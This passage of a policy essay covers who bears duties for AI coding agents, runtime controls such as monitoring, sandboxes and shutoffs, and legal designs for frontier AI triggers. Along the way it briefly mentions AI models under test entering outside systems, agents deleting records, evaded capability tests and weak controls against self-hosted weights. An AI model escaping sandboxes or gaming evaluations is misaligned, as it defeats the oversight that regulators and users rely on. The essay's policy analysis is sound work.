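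Choosing a different model from the menu also changes who is responsible. With a Claude model, Anthropic has the model provider's duties and Cursor has only the system provider's. With Composer, Cursor has both sets of duties, although the customer sees the same screen and gives the agent the same permissions. The arrangement may soon change again. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, and Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that the company has told two House committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

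The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor trained the model inside the same wrapper that customers use, with equivalent tools. The wrapper therefore helped shape the weights, and an official who tested Composer in a different one might well underestimate the model.

### Controls on a running model

Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control a model while people use it. Fifteen already have a commercial basis at large providers, which run them to bill customers and prevent abuse. Seven stand out as measures that a national regulator could order now:

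- recording the computation each request uses
- identifying customers and tracing their requests
- licensing access for each deployment
- filtering outputs
- restricting where the model runs
- limiting the rate of requests
- suspending or switching off access

Most of these duties would fall on the model's developer or a cloud company. Two other controls are specific to agents: limits on which actions an agent may take, and sandboxes, closed environments where it can run code without affecting anything else. Ansari considers these most useful to cloud platforms, which often run the agent's environment, and only supporting measures for a regulator. Of the four providers in the study, OpenAI offers the clearest ready-made sandbox, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon mostly give guidance and leave customers to build their own, so B often decides how well the agent is contained.

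The fifteen controls work best against ordinary users of a cooperative company's service. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and a skilled developer with the weights can train away any control built into the model. These controls could apply to Cursor through Fireworks, but not to someone who runs Kimi on their own hardware, because that person doesn't use a cloud platform.

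These ratings indicate whether a control is available, not how much harm it prevents. One author assigned them, and a second person re-rated seven of the twenty and agreed on five.

### Should the builder have more duties?

Some people think the model's provider can handle agent risk without a new rule. The provider trained the model and can test it in the best wrappers available. If it also hosts the model, it sees the requests and can cut off a customer. Agent builders are numerous and often small, and they can't examine the weights. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who would start with duties for the model's developer and voluntary guidance for builders, and regulate builders directly only later.

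This works only if A finds what other people will find. The Princeton researchers built CORE-Bench, yet a model that scored 42 percent in their wrapper scored 78 percent in someone else's. A lab with more staff would presumably do better, but it can't test its model in wrappers that haven't been written yet. The EU requires A to keep assessing the risks after launch, which is sensible, but the rule applies only to models with systemic risk. On the figures above, Moonshot would have had no such duty for Kimi K2.5.

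The case for giving builders more duties is that only they see the whole system. A model that misunderstands a request gives a bad answer when it runs as a chatbot, but it can delete patient records when it has write access to a hospital's database. The model's developer may never learn that the database exists. The builder can make the agent ask before it deletes anything, keep a log and withhold passwords the agent doesn't need. These limits matter even when nobody intends harm, as when models under test entered outside systems in summer 2026.

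A duty on every builder would go too far, though, because it would cover a student who connects a model to a calendar. Much wrapper software is also free to download, so the builder may be the user, with no company in between to regulate. New EU rules on liability for defective products give builders another reason to be careful. They cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate people for harm and don't require anyone to test an agent beforehand.

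The two sides are partly talking about different risks. A is better placed to find out whether a model can write a working cyberattack, and B is better placed to decide what an agent can reach. The AI Act roughly follows that division when A's model poses systemic risk and B's use is high-risk, but it leaves a gap when neither is true. If a firm lightly fine-tunes a model like Kimi K2.5 and sells it as a coding agent with access to its customers' servers, the Act requires neither the model's developer to test for systemic risk nor the firm to manage the agent's risks.

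## Ways to write rules that survive a change in delivery

The EU could add coding agents to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but firms might soon sell the same abilities in another form. Lawmakers can write longer-lasting rules in several ways, and older fields of law, from copyright to drug control, show roughly what the drawbacks of each are.

### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, set out the basic trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide in advance what people may do. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to study the problem first, but standards take more work to apply because drivers have to guess what a court would decide and the court then has to decide.

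Suppose a rule costs R to write and a each time someone applies it, while a standard costs S to write and b to apply. Over N uses, the rule is cheaper if:

R + aN < S + bN, or N > (R − S) / (b − a)

If a rule costs $20 million to write and $10,000 per use, and a standard costs $2 million to write and $100,000 per use, the rule becomes cheaper after 200 uses. Drivers collectively use a traffic rule that many times within seconds. But Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the AI frontier in 2025. If ten firms each make four relevant decisions a year, the rule takes five years to pay for itself. Lawmakers may have to rewrite it after two, so on these invented figures the standard is the better choice.

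The arithmetic leaves out harm, however. Courts usually apply a standard after something has gone wrong, which works better for harm that can be repaired, such as a dented car, than for the theft of a model. Firms also have to be able to predict what a standard requires, and they cannot plan for criteria that the government leaves unspecified. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the AI policy group ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier model releases on such criteria.

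### Defining the activity by what it does

A lawmaker can describe an activity by its function and leave out the technology. The Clinton administration recommended this for online commerce in 1997, saying that rules should neither require nor assume a particular technology.

US copyright law has a rule that survived a change in delivery. In 1968 and 1974 the Supreme Court held that cable companies did not "perform" the broadcasts they relayed, so they owed copyright owners nothing. Congress responded in 1976 by defining public performance to include transmitting a performance to the public "by means of any device or process". In 2012 a start-up called Aereo began renting each subscriber a tiny antenna and streaming television from a separate copy made for that person. Aereo argued that each stream was a private performance to one viewer. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo six to three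 in 2014, largely because it did much the same thing as a cable company, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy within months.

The definition covered a delivery model that did not exist in 1976, but the ruling left other companies unsure whether it applied to them. The majority said it was not deciding about cloud storage, and Justice Scalia complained in dissent that resemblance to cable television was hardly a test. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops had pointed out in 2006 that the more general a law's wording, the less it tells people about their own case. Paul Ohm, writing about surveillance law in 2010, saw an advantage in naming the technology, because legislators have to reconsider the law when that technology disappears. A technology-neutral law can extend government powers to new technologies without any debate.

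Drafters can also pick the wrong function. Section 13 of the AGPL was aimed at running a service but applies to modifying the program.

Officials can sometimes get the benefit of a functional definition without a new law by reading existing rules according to their purpose. Tröger (2014), in *How Special Are They?*, argues that supervisors could have stopped much of the conduit business by reading bank rules this way. A European directive set no capital charge for certain promises of liquidity lasting less than a year. Banks kept each promise under a year but renewed it automatically, so in practice it supported assets with much longer terms. Tröger thinks a supervisor who asked what capital was for would have treated these promises as full guarantees.

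Tröger expects this approach to stop only schemes designed to evade the rules, without blocking useful innovations. For that to work, supervisors must be able to tell the two apart, and banks must know beforehand how supervisors will interpret the text. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic is an example of what can happen otherwise, because it gave "export" a meaning that contradicted the department's own published advice.

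### Howey's orange groves

The best-known successful functional test comes from a US securities case about orange groves. The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies to register securities and publish information about them before selling them to the public. Its definition of a security lists instruments such as stocks and bonds, and also "investment contracts", which Congress did not define.

The W. J. Howey Company grew citrus fruit in Florida and sold strips of its groves, mostly to guests at its nearby resort hotel. A buyer got a deed to the land and could hire anyone to tend the trees. But most of the land came with a contract, usually for ten years, under which Howey's sister company did all the work, pooled the fruit and paid each owner a share of the profits. These owners could not enter the grove without permission. When the SEC sued, Howey replied that it was selling land and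 a service to tend it, and two lower courts agreed.

In 1946 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. It held that an investment contract is any scheme in which a person invests money in a common enterprise and is led to expect profits solely from the efforts of others. The Court called this "a flexible rather than a static principle". Although the buyers had received deeds, the Court based its decision on what they had paid for, which was a share in a fruit business.

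| Case | What people bought | Was it an investment contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Marketing (1967) | Live beavers, which other firms looked after and bred | Yes |
| Forman (1975) | "Stock" in a housing cooperative, which entitled the holder to rent a flat | No |
| Life Partners (1996) | Shares in the life insurance of terminally ill people | No, though another appeals court disagreed about a similar scheme in 2005 |
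| Edwards (2004) | Payphones, which the seller leased back for a fixed monthly payment | Yes |
| Ripple (2023) | XRP, a digital token | Yes when Ripple sold to institutions, no when it sold anonymously on exchanges |

The test can also exclude something that has the name of a security. The tenants in Forman bought what was called stock, but they bought it to get a home, so it was not a security.

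Courts have had to revise the test. If profits must come "solely" from other people's efforts, a promoter can avoid the test by giving each investor a trivial job, so in 1973 a federal appeals court began asking whether other people's efforts were the significant ones. Appeals courts still disagree about whether a "common enterprise" requires investors to pool their money.

The crypto disputes show how expensive this uncertainty can be. In 2017 the SEC warned that digital tokens could be investment contracts. Telegram, a messaging company, still raised $1.7 billion for a planned token, and agreed in 2020 to return $1.2 billion to investors after a judge blocked the launch. The SEC sued Ripple in December 2020. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres reached the split result in the table, and within weeks Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same New York court, rejected her distinction in a case against Terraform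 Labs. Ripple paid a $125 million penalty, and the appeals ended only in August 2025. By then the SEC, under new leadership, had dropped its case against the exchange Coinbase.

Turning an investment into a token did not by itself exempt it from the Securities Act, so the Act's trigger still worked. But companies learned whether the Act covered them years after raising the money, and the answer depended partly on the judge and on who ran the SEC. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a long bill meant to replace much of the case law for digital assets with detailed definitions.

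Howey also helps correct a selection bias in histories of loopholes. People write about the GPL and bank conduits because something went wrong, while a rule that keeps working attracts little attention. But Howey is famous because it lasted, so it can't show how often broad tests succeed. To find out, someone would have to pick a group of statutes from a single year without knowing their fate and follow every one. I know of no such study for most fields of technology law.

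The 1933 definition of a security combines specific terms with a vague one. The specific terms settle most cases without a lawsuit, including whether ordinary company shares are securities. The vague term, "investment contract", has been applied to unusual cases, such as investments in beavers and digital tokens. An AI law could do the same by listing downloads, APIs and other known forms of supply, then adding a general clause for anything equivalent.

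### Regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach duties to the company instead of the model. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. The company would have duties for all its frontier work, including models it never releases. They compare this to financial supervision, since a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a pill doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

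Under this approach, a covered company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities it had found. It would also report any decision likely to produce a large gain in capability, whatever it called the result. This avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. It also deals with dangers that no single model creates. For example, if a company has a powerful agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with some, the two might be dangerous together even if neither is very dangerous alone.

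One objection is that a company could avoid the rule by splitting itself up. A lab that spends $2.4 billion a year could divide the work among three subsidiaries that each spend $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous models may come from companies well behind the frontier. At the chip prices used earlier for distillation, 10^26 training operations would cost about $174 million, so a company could train a model above the state laws' threshold while spending far less than $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. They suggest investing heavily in protecting infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies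 would still need rules of their own.

Critics also doubt that company size is the right measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expressed scepticism about generic thresholds such as headcount, which take no account of what a firm builds. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agreed in its commentary on the report that different AI policies merit different inclusion criteria. For instance, a law on discrimination in hiring has to cover many small firms that a law on frontier development can safely leave out.

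### Triggers at training or at a measured capability

A duty can also begin when a developer trains a model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the usual reasons for measuring training compute: it correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model, officials can verify it fairly easily, and a high threshold spares small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that these advantages came from a period when developers improved models mainly by making pre-training larger, so officials could roughly predict the result by following the chips and electricity. A law built on that assumption works less well when models improve in other ways.

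Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how to count them if a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, or if a model keeps learning while customers use it. If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, a small successor might inherit its abilities but fall below the threshold. Two states could settle these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one but not the other. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises industry recommendations that leave a teacher model's training out of the count, and suggests that policymakers might regulate developers or families of models.

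A trigger based on measured capability tracks the danger more closely, but people can cheat on tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. Abilities are also hardest to measure during training, when some of the dangers may first appear. A law could weaken the incentive not to look by requiring outside tests of every developer above a simple spending or compute threshold. Whether a developer gets the heavier duties would then depend on the results.

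### Letting an agency move the line

Legislators can let an agency add to the list of things a law covers. US drug law has worked this way since 1984, when chemists were selling slightly altered versions of banned drugs. The attorney general can ban a new substance temporarily, on 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent hazard. Chemists responded by altering the drugs again, so in 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration banned a class of substances related to fentanyl, and Congress made that ban permanent in 2025. Some scientists objected that the class included harmless substances and possible treatments, which the ban made difficult to study.

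The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power to change the 10^25 threshold, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the member states. An American agency would need clear permission from Congress, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute and, under the "major questions doctrine", expect Congress to authorise decisions of great importance explicitly. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses both changes in US law. Officials must also be willing to use the power, and it is not encouraging that the US stability council's list of designated non-banks is empty.

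Another possibility is a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. The Cato Institute credits FINRA with keeping pace with its industry. An essay in Lawfare describes a version for AI that officials in the executive branch are considering, whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Critics fear that such a body would be captured by the industry or would write stifling rules. The essay argues that every regulatory scheme faces both hazards and that careful design can limit them.

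### Looking past the legal form

Tax law has long had rules against arrangements that satisfy the words of a statute but defeat its purpose. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares her company owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it within a week, which qualified on paper as a tax-free reorganisation. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that she owed the tax because the second company had no business purpose.

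Congress wrote this idea into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax saving, and have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty for failing this test is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not disclose the facts. Britain's general anti-abuse rule, from 2013, is more limited. It applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and officials must consult an independent panel before using it. This protects ordinary tax planning but makes the rule slow to use.

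An AI law could use such a rule against a lab that divided its spending among subsidiaries. The rule would do much less about changes in delivery, because most of them have a real commercial purpose. If the law applies only to downloads, a developer that hosts its model for business reasons is not covered, however closely a court examines its motives.

### Dates for review and expiry

Some laws require a fresh decision at fixed intervals. US law forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exceptions, which last three years. One exception let people unlock their mobile phones to change networks. In 2012 the Librarian declined to extend it to phones bought after January 2013, so unlocking a new phone without the carrier's permission became illegal. More than 100,000 people signed a petition, and Congress restored the exception in August 2014.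 The review worked as designed, but it led to a ban of about eighteen months that almost nobody wanted.

A law can also include a way to learn from experience without having an expiry date. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), the AI Act requires reports from regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out new systems under official supervision, and the reports must recommend changes to the Act where relevant. *Testbed Europe* describes the Act as less stable than people like to believe. The July 2026 amendment, for example, postponed the high-risk duties and moved the deadline for setting up national sandboxes to August 2027, so companies that had prepared early gained little from doing so.

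### Triggers proposed in November 2026

Recent proposals for frontier AI combine several of these techniques. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that Anthropic has long supported compulsory risk assessments for models on sale. His new outline for legislation, as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would require an assessment earlier, whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

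Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. This is meant to prevent models from building their successors faster than people can follow. Because the rule applies to a particular use of the model, it holds whether or not the company has released the model.

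Suppose a lab finishes training a model on 1 March and must wait 60 days. Until 30 April its staff may use the model to look for security flaws but not to design the next model. The drafter has to decide whether the wait also covers copies saved in February, which may be nearly as good. The word "significantly" also causes difficulty, because a lab could make ten improvements of 3 percent each, none of which looks significant, though together they come to 34 percent. The law could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one that completed a wait.

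The line between permitted and forbidden work is harder to draw. An engineer might use the new model to speed up software that serves both customers and training runs. Amodei accepts that AI's contribution to AI research ranges from mundane coding to full autonomy, and he tries to draw a principled line with the waiting period. To enforce it, officials would need to see how the company uses the model internally, which is one argument for his proposal to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees.

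Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, though the recommended wait is 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the difference to competitive pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. He supposes for the sake of argument that a dangerous model is six generations away, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

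Lifland is less dismissive. His group estimates with its forecasting model that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from very wide ranges, and the longer estimate generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement.

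Other proposals use different triggers. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that OpenAI's leaders want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive levels of capability. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of each company's computing power that goes to making models more capable, with auditors verifying how the company divides it. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway progress by a year. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes the simplicity of such limits but thinks companies could game them fairly easily.

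| Proposal | Trigger | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's risk assessments | Starting to train or internally use a new frontier model | Call the model an update |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones | Improve it in small steps |
| OpenAI's capability levels | Reaching the next level | Test the model less thoroughly |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | Spending too large a share of compute on capabilities research | Record research as customer service |
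| Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity rule | Spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Divide the spending among companies |

None of these triggers depends on release, so a company would not end its duty merely by moving a model from downloads to hosting, or from hosting to internal use. The weak points in the last column are in the definitions and measurements, and a regulator would need good access to the company to address them.

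### The case against anticipation

Lawmakers who try to write for the future often guess wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei concedes that good policy was hard to design early because nobody knew what effects AI would have. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, aimed at the next generation of very large models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that the next leap came from reasoning models such as o1.

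A broad trigger can also cover too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other opportunities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who posted a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. Large companies have lawyers to handle these requirements, but a smaller company might stop using AI or never start.

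Defenders may suffer too. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that security comes from spreading protective tools widely, and that a few licensed gatekeepers would slow that spread. This argument is stronger against a rule that delays sales than against Amodei's waiting period, which restricts only one use. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, adds that rules on frontier development are much harder to enforce than domestic rules on particular applications, because compliance is harder to verify.

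The alternative is a narrow rule that officials amend quickly. American chip controls are a fair test of this approach. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400, and later the H800, a similarly limited version of the H100. Officials dropped the data-speed condition in rules that took effect in November 2023, about thirteen months after the original controls. That is quick for a government, but DeepSeek later trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 H800s.

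A year's delay is tolerable if officials can undo what happens in the meantime. They could stop further sales of the H800 but could not get back the chips already in China, and they would be equally unable to get back published weights. Amending a rule takes longer when it requires a legislature. Congress took seventeen years to deal with nonbank banks.

One compromise is to plan for what information will be needed and leave the heavier decisions until later. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development, without specifying when anyone should use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise think the main job of regulation for now is to help the public and officials understand the risks. If a reporting duty turns out to be too broad, it creates some unnecessary paperwork but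 doesn't stop useful work, as an overly broad ban can. Reports alone have limits, though. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

Ordinary liability law can fill part of that gap without anyone having to predict how models will be delivered. A company that fails to take reasonable care may have to pay for the harm, whether it sold a copy of its model, hosted it or used it in-house. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports Amodei's view that new legislation should leave this liability intact, and that following the legislation should not protect a careless company. Liability of this kind is the purest form of Kaplow's standard, and it has the usual drawback that courts apply it only after the harm has happened. For a catastrophe,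 the damages might exceed everything the company owns.
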